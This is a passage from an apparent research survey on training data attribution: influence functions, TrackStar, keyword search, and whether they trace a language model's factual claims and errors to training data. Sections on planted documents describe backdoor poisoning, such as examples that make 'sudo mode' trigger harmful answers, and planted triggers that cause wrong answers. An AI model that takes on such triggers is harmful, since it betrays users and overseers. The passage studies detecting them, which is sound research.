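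Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score, now a standard test, with TRAK. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, often half of it, and adds up the attribution scores of the documents in each subset to predict how a model trained on that subset would handle a query. The researcher then trains a model on each subset and computes the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. Removing half the data has a much larger effect than removing one document, so noise matters less.

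It still lowers the score. If $\rho$ is the correlation without training noise, $\lambda$ now stands for the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the real effect, and the researcher averages $R$ training runs per subset, the expected result is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but Vary and colleagues found that the rank correlation behaves almost identically. It implies a maximum that even a perfect attribution method could reach:

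| Task | Noise divided by effect ($\lambda$) | Maximum with one run | Maximum with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photos (ResNet-9) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Matching questions to answers (BERT) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (GPT-2) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On the photo task, a researcher who trained one model per subset could mistake a perfect method for a mediocre one. This supports the claim that noise spoiled some of the older tests, which mostly used images.

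The defence works less well for language. With five runs per subset, EK-FAC scored 0.464 on GPT-2. Correcting for noise raises this only to about 0.48, so most of the gap to a perfect score must have other causes. A correlation of 0.48 is far better than the near-zero results of Bae and colleagues, and it shows that influence functions can partly predict the results of retraining. But it came from averaging the scores of ten models, and GPT-2 is a small model that the researchers only fine-tuned. The queries were also whole documents, and predicting how half the training data affects the loss on a document is much easier than identifying the training page responsible for a single word.

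Testing takes a lot of compute even at this scale. The GPT-2 experiment used 400 subsets with 20 training runs each, or 8,000 fine-tuned models. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from two runs per subset and corrected for it, which let them reproduce the usual five-run score with 2 to 5 times fewer runs across the three tasks. That would help researchers who work with small models, but even 2,000 runs of a large model would still be impractical.

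### Following every training step

Another response to the critique is to drop the assumption that training reached a minimum, and to follow a document's effect through the training run itself. This is called unrolled differentiation. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as a document loses weight. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the rule for updating it:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \delta_t\, \nabla L(\theta_t, z)$$

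Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ is the Hessian for the current batch, $B$ is the number of documents in the batch, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains document $z$ and 0 otherwise. Each use of the document adds a contribution. At each step, the factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ multiplies the earlier contributions, which shrinks them in directions where the loss curves strongly upwards. TracIn omits this factor, so it doesn't account for later training that reverses or amplifies a document's effect.

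In the ten-point fit, unrolling is more accurate than the influence formula when training stops early. Skipping the outlier in all three training steps would have left the parameter 0.170 lower. Unrolling gives an estimate of 0.158, and the influence formula gives 0.116. With longer training, the gap between them closes as both estimates approach the 0.09 from the previous section.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the step sizes shrink suitably, training converges to a minimum, and several further conditions hold, the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression problem, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training. The proof doesn't require a convex loss, so it justifies using influence functions on neural networks better than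 their original derivation did. But it requires long training, and training of large language models often stops well before the loss settles.

Unrolling tends to be more accurate than influence functions in experiments, according to Mlodozeniec and colleagues. But it needs more storage, because every document has its own vector $r_t$, with one entry for each model parameter. For a model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each, one vector takes up 16 gigabytes, and vectors for 365 million passages would need nearly six million terabytes.

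Working backwards through training from a query avoids this, because a single pass gives the effects of all documents on that query. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, works this way. Each claim in a biography is a separate query, however, and needs its own pass through every training step. SOURCE needs less computation because it divides training into a few segments and approximates what happened within each one. Vary and colleagues ran it with three segments and two checkpoints per segment, so it required gradients and curvature from six saved models, compared with one for an ordinary influence function.

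### Planted documents in language models

Leave-one-out retraining is infeasible for large language models, so critics have tested influence functions in other ways. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on small datasets where they knew what kind of example should matter for each query. The three tasks were to find the harmful examples behind a harmful answer, examples of the same type as the query, and the poisoned examples that made a phrase such as "sudo mode" trigger harmful behaviour.

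They tested two influence functions, LiSSA and DataInf, which approximate the Hessian in different ways, along with plain gradient similarity. For comparison, they ranked examples by how closely the model's internal states resembled those for the query, which requires no gradients. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Internal states |
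|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7% | 98% |
| Same emotion (5 types) | 27% | 27% | 33% | 89% |
| Same grammar exercise (10 types) | 14% | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Same arithmetic problem (10 types) | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Poisoned examples, 1 trigger | 72% | 72% | 73% | 100% |
| Poisoned examples, 5 triggers | 43% | 43% | 26% | 100% |

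When 8% of the examples were harmful, none of the gradient methods on Llama-2-7B beat the 8% success rate of choosing an example at random. In one case, the top-ranked example for an answer about insider trading was a harmless text about recycling paper.

One objection is that Li and colleagues assumed which examples were influential and didn't measure it. This has some force for the emotion and grammar tasks, where an example of another type could still have taught the model something relevant. It has much less for the harmful examples, which the gradient methods missed. Fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the model's rate of harmful answers at 0.5%, while adding the harmful examples raised it to about 90%, so those examples were collectively responsible for the increase.

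Li and colleagues propose three causes. They argue first that the Hessian of a large fine-tuned model has curvature in only a few directions, so its damped inverse is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the curvature correction would do almost nothing. This fits the near-identical results of LiSSA and gradient similarity, but the correction could still matter a great deal if the relevant gradients lie in the few curved directions. With damping of 0.1, a flat direction gets a weight of 10, while a direction with curvature 10 gets a weight of about 0.1. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the query's gradient in their regression problem lay almost entirely in curved directions.

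The second proposed cause is uncertain convergence. The gradient methods' accuracy fluctuated between checkpoints during fine-tuning, while the method based on internal states stayed accurate. This agrees with what Bae and colleagues found about unfinished training.

The third argument is that changes in parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning both moved Llama-2-7B's parameters by a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This is the weakest of the three arguments because it relies only on distance. An influence function multiplies the change in parameters by the query's gradient. It therefore accounts for direction as well as distance, which matters because two changes of equal size can affect an answer differently.

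### Which behaviour the query measures

Two years later, three of the same researchers offered a further explanation. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an influence score depends on three choices: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the training process that responds to this change. Methods that make different choices can rank documents differently even if each computes its own quantity perfectly.

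One test used a simple convex classifier of clothing images, for which the exact effects could be calculated. Ranking training examples by their influence on the loss gave substantially different results from ranking them by their influence on the correct label's raw score, before its conversion into a probability. The training process mattered even more. Rankings based on a single gradient step were almost unrelated to those based on the inverse Hessian. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, but the user still has to decide which ranking is relevant.

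Their experiment with Qwen3-8B is closer to the problem of long answers. They fine-tuned the model on science questions whose answers came with written explanations, and planted examples that linked a trigger in certain contexts to a wrong answer. They searched for the planted examples with queries that covered either the whole response or only the raw score of the answer token. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scored about 0.11.

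| Method | Loss over the whole response | Loss over the explanation | Raw score of the answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| TracIn | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| TRAK | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| LESS | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Averaging over the whole response dilutes the signal from the one wrong token, as a query on all of Lindqvarn's biography does. A narrower query isn't always better, because it has to cover the words that express the error. When Li and colleagues planted examples with mismatched explanations instead of wrong answers, gradient similarity scored 0.60 with a query on the explanation and 0.24 with one on the answer.

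They also tested whether the examples TracIn found had caused the behaviour. Removing the top 10% and fine-tuning again cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. TracIn therefore passed a direct test by intervention on a modern language model. Similarity of internal states, which clearly performed best in 2024, reached only 0.49 here, and its results varied widely between runs. It often picked harmless examples that contained the trigger in a context where it had no effect.

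The earlier failures therefore don't apply to every gradient method, but only TracIn with a well-chosen query succeeded. The other three methods stayed at 0.22 or below with the same query. LESS, like TracIn, uses checkpoints from the whole training run, so using them was not enough by itself. The language-model experiment didn't include EK-FAC or any other influence function with a full curvature correction, so it doesn't directly address the 2024 results for those methods. The planted examples also repeatedly taught the model one consistent error with a clear trigger, whereas an error like "Gothenburg" may come from a handful of unrelated pages, none of which mentions Lindqvarn's death.

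## Whether influence finds the sources of facts the model knows

Edda Lindqvarn's biography correctly gives her home town as Umeå. Suppose the model learned this from a page in its training data. If an influence method can't find that page, its failure to find a source for "Gothenburg" is very weak evidence that no source exists. Anyone who wants to use influence to check doubtful claims therefore needs to know how well it finds the sources of facts the model has learned.

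Success can mean finding either supporting documents or influential ones. A supporting document states or directly implies the claim, as the page about Lindqvarn does. An influential document changed the model's output, whatever its content. A list of botanists from Umeå that never mentions Lindqvarn could make "Umeå" more probable, while a fifth copy of her page might barely affect that probability.

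Researchers typically use mean reciprocal rank to measure how well a method finds supporting documents. If the first supporting document is ranked fourth, the query scores 1/4, and these scores are averaged over all queries. A method that always ranks a supporting document first scores 1.

### Early tests against keyword search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for this task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences with known facts, then picked facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each fact, the methods had to rank the supporting sentences above 300 distractors. Some distractors shared words with the query, some had the same answer, and the rest were random.

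BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that uses no information from the model, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78. TracIn scored 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from the original training. A comparison of the model's internal states scored 0.64.

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that mT5 had already partly learned many of these facts, since its original training data included Wikipedia. Fine-tuning would then change the model little and produce small gradients, a problem they called saturation. To avoid it, they invented facts about entities with names such as "entity-4", which also appeared as "IV-entity" to make keyword matching harder. On these facts, TracIn always ranked a supporting sentence first, and 99.5% of its top ten results were correct, compared with 52% for BM25. Gradients can therefore find the source of a fact when the fact is new, the training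 set is small and the checkpoints cover the period when the model learned it.

Keyword search can return relevant documents that contradict the claim. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) grouped the training texts by topic and had a language model judge whether each text in the relevant groups supported the query. On 10,000 examples from the 2022 benchmark, this method had an F1 of 0.72, against 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. On a dataset where some passages refute the claims, it scored 0.91 and BM25 scored 0.55. Finding documents that state a fact therefore doesn't require gradients, but neither FASTTRACK nor BM25 shows whether a document affected the model.

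### Searching a whole training set

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar at a far larger scale, on 5,415 facts and a model with eight billion parameters. They first searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and also tested TRAK, an older gradient method from Park and colleagues, on them. TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors per query to 0.001 against all 19.6 million sentences.

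A decent score can drop this sharply because the search is so much larger. If a method ranks a supporting sentence above 99.9% of other sentences, on average fewer than one of 300 distractors will outrank it, but about 19,600 of 19.6 million will. High scores on small candidate sets are therefore poor evidence that a method could search real training data. Chang and colleagues attribute TRAK's failure mainly to the quantity it differentiates, which suits classifiers better than language models, and to its lack of normalisation.

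They then searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web text the model was trained on. A separate language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact, with error rates of 11% to 13% in a manual check.

The tail-patch test measures a retrieved passage's influence by training the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The score is the average change over the top ten passages.

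| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average tail-patch change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko (similarity of text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. In the Wikipedia search, even the sentences that the benchmark lists as correct sources raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices, so the difference in effect isn't only due to BM25 choosing badly.

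Some of TrackStar's top passages were odd. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the first result was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. For a Dutch writer's native language, the first result said he was born in Amsterdam, which is a reasonable basis for a guess. For the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the first result was an announcement for a comics podcast. Of all the top passages, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name.

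### How much the tail-patch test proves

The design of the tail-patch test favours gradient methods. As in TracIn, the product of the document's gradient and the query's gradient estimates how one training step on the document changes the loss on the query. Ranking documents by gradient products is therefore close to predicting the test result, whereas BM25 does not use the model. Yet the uncorrected dot product did worst. Chang and colleagues were surprised that normalisation improved the tail-patch scores, and concluded that it removes noise.

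The test also measures how a document would change the model now, which may differ from how it changed the model during training. If the model already fits Lindqvarn's page well, another training step on it will change little, while a page the model fits poorly could score higher even if it contributed nothing to the answer.

TrackStar's advantage may not extend to longer text either. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* applies a similar test to 25 whole sentences written by a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. One step on TrackStar's top ten passages changed a sentence's probability by 8.9% on average, compared with 8.8% for random passages. BM25's top ten changed it by 57%, and the top ten from the paper's own gradient method changed it by 78%.

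The study ran TrackStar without its correction for features that the queries share, but this probably doesn't explain the result. In Chang and colleagues' Wikipedia search, leaving out that correction lowered the tail-patch score only from 0.90 to 0.87. A bigger difference is that the newer test also counts a passage as influential if it makes the sentence less probable, which makes the test a poor fit for finding sources. Still, the result suggests that a method that works on one-word answers may not work on sentences from a biography.

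### When the source shares few words with the answer

Benchmarks built from real facts favor keyword search, because a sentence that states a fact usually contains the same names as the query. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage. They fine-tuned models on about 5,500 short statements, after consistently replacing one answer with another in some of them. For instance, they changed the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, to Canada. The models then sometimes made the same substitution for new subjects, such as claiming that Pietro Ferrero had died in Canada. The task was to trace such answers to the altered statements.

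The table shows the share of correct sources that each method placed in its top 50, for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of results comes from a version of the 2022 benchmark.

| Method | Real facts | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87% | 31% |
| Similarity of internal states | 37% | 63% |
| Gradient cosine | 26% | 63% |
| LESS | 4% | 49% |
| Gradient dot product | 1% | 23% |

The ranking reversed when shared words no longer helped find the sources. But gradients had no clear advantage over internal states on this model, though gradient cosine led on two smaller models.

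The altered task also differs from fact tracing. The caciocavallo example doesn't state where Ferrero died, but it helped teach the model to replace Italy with Canada. This benchmark therefore tests whether a method can find documents that influenced an answer, rather than documents that support it.

Jiao and colleagues also removed the ten examples each method ranked highest for each altered entity, then retrained the model. They used queries on which the model had made the substitution in all five test runs. After retraining without the examples ranked highest by gradient cosine, Llama-3.1-8B made the substitution only 1% of the time, compared with 20% for internal states and 27% for BM25. Retraining alone might have lowered these rates a little, but that can't explain the differences between the methods.

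On real facts, the results are more surprising: LESS had found only 4% of the supporting examples, yet removing its top ten examples left 29% of the model's answers correct, while removing BM25's top ten left 39%. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. This is better evidence than the tail-patch test provides that documents can affect a factual answer without stating the fact. However, the comparison has no control that removes random examples. The fine-tuning sets were also small, so each example matters far more than a page does among hundreds of millions.

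### Factual questions and reasoning questions

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank five million training documents by influence for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The top 500 documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one.

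Those rates depend on reading many documents. The smaller model's lists for the 40 factual questions had 20,000 entries in total, and the answer appeared in 30 of them. Some of these documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so an English keyword search might have missed them.

The rates are also hard to interpret as success rates for facts the models know. The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the best source for a question may not have been among them. Ruis and colleagues also chose the questions so that each model answered half of them wrongly, and there is no particular reason to expect the documents that influenced a wrong answer to contain the right one.

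Results for reasoning questions were very different. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 7.4% of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's, even though the sample contained answers to many of the individual steps. Documents that demonstrate the method ranked highly instead. When the task was to calculate the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for doing so in 16 of 20 questions for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger one.

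The influence scores of individual documents are consistent with this difference. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others, while most factual questions depended on largely separate sets of documents. Relative to how improbable the answer was, the top documents also had more influence on factual answers than on slope answers, and that influence varied more from question to question. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models rely on specific, infrequent documents for facts and on general procedures for reasoning. Some claims in a biography may therefore have no supporting document, such as an age at retirement that the model worked out from other facts.

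### Retraining without a fact's sentences

None of these studies establishes which pretraining text taught a model a particular fact. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to do this by removing the text and training again. They trained two models with about 356 million parameters each, one on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and the other on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

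The facts came from a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The researchers counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of its question. They considered only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

For every fact that a model had learned, the researchers deleted all the sentences that named both of the fact's entities. They also deleted sentences that named only one of the two, but kept them if that entity appeared in 30,000 or more sentences, because removing every mention of France, for example, would have changed the whole corpus. This removed 0.6% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% in Wikipedia. They then trained new models from scratch on what remained.

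| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with enough support | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned by the original model | 113 | 659 |
| Lost after the deletions | 52 | 261 |
| Still correct after the deletions | 61 | 398 |
| Newly correct after the deletions | 30 | 158 |
| Accuracy before and after | 18.8% → 15.1% | 20.5% → 17.3% |

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points, but these net figures understate the effect of the deletions because newly correct answers offset many of the losses. The retrained models lost 46% and 40% of the facts the original models had learned. Sindlinger and colleagues think some of the gains came from removing competing answers. For instance, with "Warsaw" mostly gone from the training data, a model could correctly answer "Prague" when asked for the Czech capital.

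The models nevertheless still got most of the learned facts right. The filter may have missed some spellings or ways of referring to an entity, and sentences about very common entities stayed in the data. The models could also have guessed correctly from general patterns, such as a link between a surname and a country.

The lost facts are also an imperfect test set. The researchers did each training run only once, so ordinary variation between runs might account for some of the 261 lost Wikipedia facts.

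### What the three methods found

Sindlinger and colleagues searched for the sources of the lost facts with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction. Each search covered five million random sentences plus the sentences they had deleted for that fact. They used contrastive queries and counted a result as correct if it named both entities. Every fact had at least ten such sentences, so a perfect method could have filled its top ten with correct results.

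The best results were 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Random choice would have scored close to zero, so the methods detected a real signal. But on Wikipedia, an average of at least seven of the top ten sentences lacked one or both halves of the fact. TrackStar did best on facts, K-FAC was close behind, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

The same methods did better on some kinds of grammar, so the low scores on facts don't come from a general failure of the software. For sentences such as "There are few cars", where only certain quantifiers can follow "there are", up to 86% of the top ten were examples of the pattern. But results for reflexive pronouns, at 30%, were about as poor as those for facts.

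BM25 did worse than the best gradient method on facts, seemingly contradicting Chang and colleagues, because the query was contrastive. Subtracting the keyword score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris", so BM25 favors sentences that mention France but not Germany. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially and the gradient rankings for facts hardly changed. This study therefore gives no reason to prefer gradients to keyword search for finding supporting documents.

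Only 19% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences for the Wikipedia model named both entities, while 66% named just one, as in a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France. Between 4% and 9% stated the same relation for a different answer, for example by naming the capital of Germany. Another 2% to 13% used a phrase like "capital of" without either entity.

### Whether texts about one entity are real causes

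A defender of influence functions can argue that these single-entity sentences are correct results. Training on many sentences about Umeå makes the model more likely to write "Umeå" in general, which raises the probability of the right answer for Lindqvarn. On this view, the benchmark should not require every source to state the fact.

Three results support the argument. The passages TrackStar chose affected the model more than supporting passages did, and Jiao and colleagues found that removing the examples LESS chose harmed the model more than removing those BM25 chose. The 398 Wikipedia facts that the model still answered correctly after the deletion also show that a model can produce a correct answer without most of the sentences that state it.

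Some of the single-entity results look like side effects of the scoring, though. In K-FAC's top ten, 22% of the sentences had no finite verb, and most of these were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation, which gives short and long texts equal weight. The city's name accounts for much of such a fragment's gradient, so it closely matches a query about that city even if the model learned very little from it.

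Their retraining experiment can't settle the question, because for all but the most common entities it removed both the sentences that name one entity and the sentences that name both. A more direct test would delete only the highly ranked sentences that name one entity, retrain, and compare how many facts the model loses with how many it loses when the sentences that name both are deleted instead.

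Even if these sentences are real causes, they explain something different from what a supporting document explains. Suppose a page about Umeå's university raises the log probability of "Umeå" by 0.3 for Lindqvarn and by the same amount for every other Swedish botanist. The page helps explain why the model favours Umeå, but not how it connected Umeå to Lindqvarn. A page that raises the log probability by 0.3 for Lindqvarn and by 0.02 for the others contains information about her. A contrastive query that compares "Umeå" with "Stockholm" would give both pages a similar score. A query that compares Lindqvarn with another botanist and keeps the town the same would distinguish the two pages.

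### Whether larger models would do better

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models that are tiny by current standards and knew only about a fifth of the facts they had a fair chance to learn. Chang and colleagues tested models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and TrackStar's results became closer to the supporting documents as the models grew and as training went on. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages for the largest model stated the fact. That is about twice the share of K-FAC's sentences that merely named both entities, although a passage has more room to state a fact than a sentence.

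The 26% figure therefore should not be applied to a large model. But even with the improvement, the method was not dependable. At eight billion parameters, TrackStar's top ten contained no supporting passage for 48.5% of facts. This rate probably overstates the problem for facts the model knows, since it got 1,592 of the 5,415 questions wrong.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Ruis and colleagues found answers less often for the 35-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one, but they had asked the larger model more obscure questions. They also cite Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models draw on text more abstractly related to the output. That could help with reasoning without making the source of a plain fact easier to find.

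Size may matter less for someone like Lindqvarn than the number of documents about her. Sindlinger and colleagues excluded facts with fewer than ten supporting sentences, and Chang and colleagues found more partial matches, such as a shared first name, when facts were rare. If only one page records that she came from Umeå, an influence method would probably find that page less often than these results suggest.

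## Tracing false claims to training data, and the problem of absent data

Some false claims come from errors in the training data. If an encyclopedia wrongly stated that Edda Lindqvarn died in Gothenburg and the model learned the error, a good attribution method should find the encyclopedia page, and the developer could then correct or delete it. Researchers call this error tracing. It is the most favourable case for training data attribution because the training data contains a page that caused the error. When a false claim results from missing knowledge, there is no such page, and it is much less clear that a search can show that the information is missing.

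### Planted errors in news summaries

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on error tracing, which used planted errors. The researchers took about 204,000 news articles with short summaries and chose four pairs of places. When an article and its summary both named the first place in a pair, they changed it to the second in the summary about half the time. "London" became "Belfast" in 1,234 summaries, or 0.6% of the data, while the articles still had "London". BART, a small summarisation model, learned to make the same swaps in new summaries. The task was to use five of these faulty summaries to find the planted examples.

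Contrastive Error Attribution also needs a corrected version of each faulty summary. It makes two copies of the model, trains one for a few steps on the wrong summaries and the other on the corrected ones, and compares the loss of each training example $z$ under the two copies:

$$S(z) = L(\theta_{\text{corrected}}, z) - L(\theta_{\text{wrong}}, z)$$

Suppose a planted example has a loss of 2.9 under the corrected copy and 2.4 under the wrong one. Its score is the difference, 0.5, because correcting the model's errors made this example harder to predict. A weather report with a loss of 2.1 under both copies scores zero. For very small training steps, the score is proportional to a contrastive query computed with plain gradient products. The method doesn't rely on that approximation, and it doesn't need a separate gradient for each training example. Finally, it trains a classifier on the 500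 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples to recognise similar errors elsewhere in the data.

Ladhak and colleagues measured mean average precision, on which a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one scored 0.8. TracIn scored 3.2, BM25 12.9 and the contrastive method 93.2.

Most of the improvement came from the contrast. On the London–Belfast swap, the full method's average precision was 96.4, which fell to 86.5 without the classifier and to 17.7 without the contrast. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2.1 to 86.8, so even a crude estimate of influence worked well when used to compare the two versions.

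Without the contrast, the method still had an AUROC of 0.93. But there were only 1,234 planted examples among far more clean ones, so this score means that nearly 15,000 clean examples ranked above a typical planted one.

Planted swaps are also unusually easy to recognise, because each one contradicts the article beside it and a classifier could learn to notice the mismatch. An encyclopedia page that gives the wrong place of death for Lindqvarn contains no such contradiction.

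### Larger models

Contrastive Error Attribution did much worse when other researchers tried it on larger models. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) planted the same four swaps in the fine-tuning data of three models with about 7 billion parameters. The method's AUROC had been at least 0.98 for every swap on BART, but on these models it was between 0.57 and 0.72, and BM25 beat it for every combination of model and swap. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Wu and colleagues ran their own version of the method on differently built data.

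Their alternative also contrasts correct and incorrect outputs. It subtracts the influence each training example already had on the model before fine-tuning and averages the scores over several checkpoints. This brought the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.94. In a check on one model and one swap, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.85 without the averaging and to 0.68 without the subtraction.

The subtraction requires a copy of the model from before it learned the error. For an error learned in fine-tuning, researchers can use the model they started with. For an error from pretraining, they would need an early checkpoint and would have to guess how early.

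Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, replace parameter gradients with two signals based on the model's hidden states. For each example, they record the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the start of the response. They join the two into one vector and use it to rank training examples by their similarity to the faulty output.

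In one test, researchers fine-tuned three models on 900 ordinary instructions and 100 that taught a single falsehood, such as that the symbol for silver is "Na" (sodium) rather than "Ag". The models repeated the falsehood when answering 78% to 87% of related questions. Of the 100 training examples that the tested attribution method ranked highest, 88% to 98% were planted, compared with 28% to 43% for a standard influence function.

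These figures are impressive, but they come from an easy version of the problem. One training example in ten carried the error, and the planted examples shared a topic and a wrong answer that set them apart from the rest. Li and colleagues compared their method with six other gradient-based methods but not with a keyword search for "Na", which might have done well. Their method also depends on the first token of a response. To trace "Gothenburg", a researcher would have to treat the biography up to that word as the prompt, which the experiments didn't test.

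### The correction has to come first

To apply Contrastive Error Attribution to the Lindqvarn biography, a user must supply the corrected claim that she died in Kiruna. But a user who can do this already knows that "Gothenburg" is false. The method can therefore at most help explain errors that someone has already found, not detect or locate them.

This matters less for Ladhak and colleagues, who wanted to clean a dataset. A handful of corrected errors led them to thousands of bad training examples, many of which could have caused errors that nobody had noticed. A reader of one biography, however, wants to know about a particular error, which may occur only once.

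Using a fact-checker to find the false claims first only partly solves this, because the checker often finds that a claim lacks support without supplying a correction for the user to put in the contrast.

Some methods need less input. Wu and colleagues' method needs a set of outputs that contain the error and a set that don't, while Li and colleagues' needs only the faulty output. The method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* requires no judgement about truth. It updates the model once to make a generated sentence more likely and once to make it less likely, then compares the loss on each training example. But because it doesn't use a corrected version of the sentence, it loses the benefit of contrasting the two.

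### Removing examples or rewriting them

An error trace is more convincing if removing the traced examples fixes the error. Ladhak and colleagues tested this on *New York Times* articles. In 18.1% of its summaries, a larger BART model named a person who did not appear in the article. They corrected 20 such summaries by hand, used each method to choose training examples to remove, and retrained the model. The table gives the percentage of summaries that still contained an unsupported name.

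| Method | 20,000 examples removed | 50,000 examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| BM25 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| Similarity of internal states | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Contrastive Error Attribution | 11.9% | 5.2% |

An automatic name check flagged roughly 23,000 training summaries, and removing them lowered the rate to 7.1%. The contrastive method achieved a lower rate only by removing about twice as many examples, and the generated summaries became slightly less similar to the human-written ones.

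These errors are closer to missing knowledge than the planted swaps are. The false names didn't need to come from any particular training example. Noisy summaries had taught the model to name people the article never mentions, and it did the same with new articles. Similarly, a method could trace "Gothenburg" to obituaries that taught the model to give a place of death whether or not it had learned one. Those obituaries would be a real cause of the error, but finding them wouldn't show whether the model had learned about Kiruna.

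Deleting the obituaries may not be the best way to correct such a habit either. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. One of the examples that supposedly weakened this behaviour pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with a response that compares them anyway.

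For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues either deleted the selected examples, 2.5% of the data, or doubled their weight. The effects were weak and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. They then kept the questions but rewrote the responses. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals and less often when they were attempts to answer. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect.

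Rewriting training responses is a promising way to train a model to answer "I don't know" when asked where Lindqvarn died, but it is poor evidence that influence scores identify causes. An influence function predicts the effect of giving an example more or less weight in training, and those predictions failed. Rewriting changes the example's content, so its effect doesn't show that the original response shaped the model's behaviour.

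Rewriting can also have side effects. In a similar experiment on refusing harmful requests, the best-performing rewrite raised one safety score from 0.79 to 0.88, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Its score for avoiding such over-refusal fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

### False statements that the model wrote itself

A complete search of the web pages and books used for training could still miss the source of an error, because models also train on their own writing. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times. Training raises the probability of everything in the attempts that reached the right answer, including any false statements in their reasoning.

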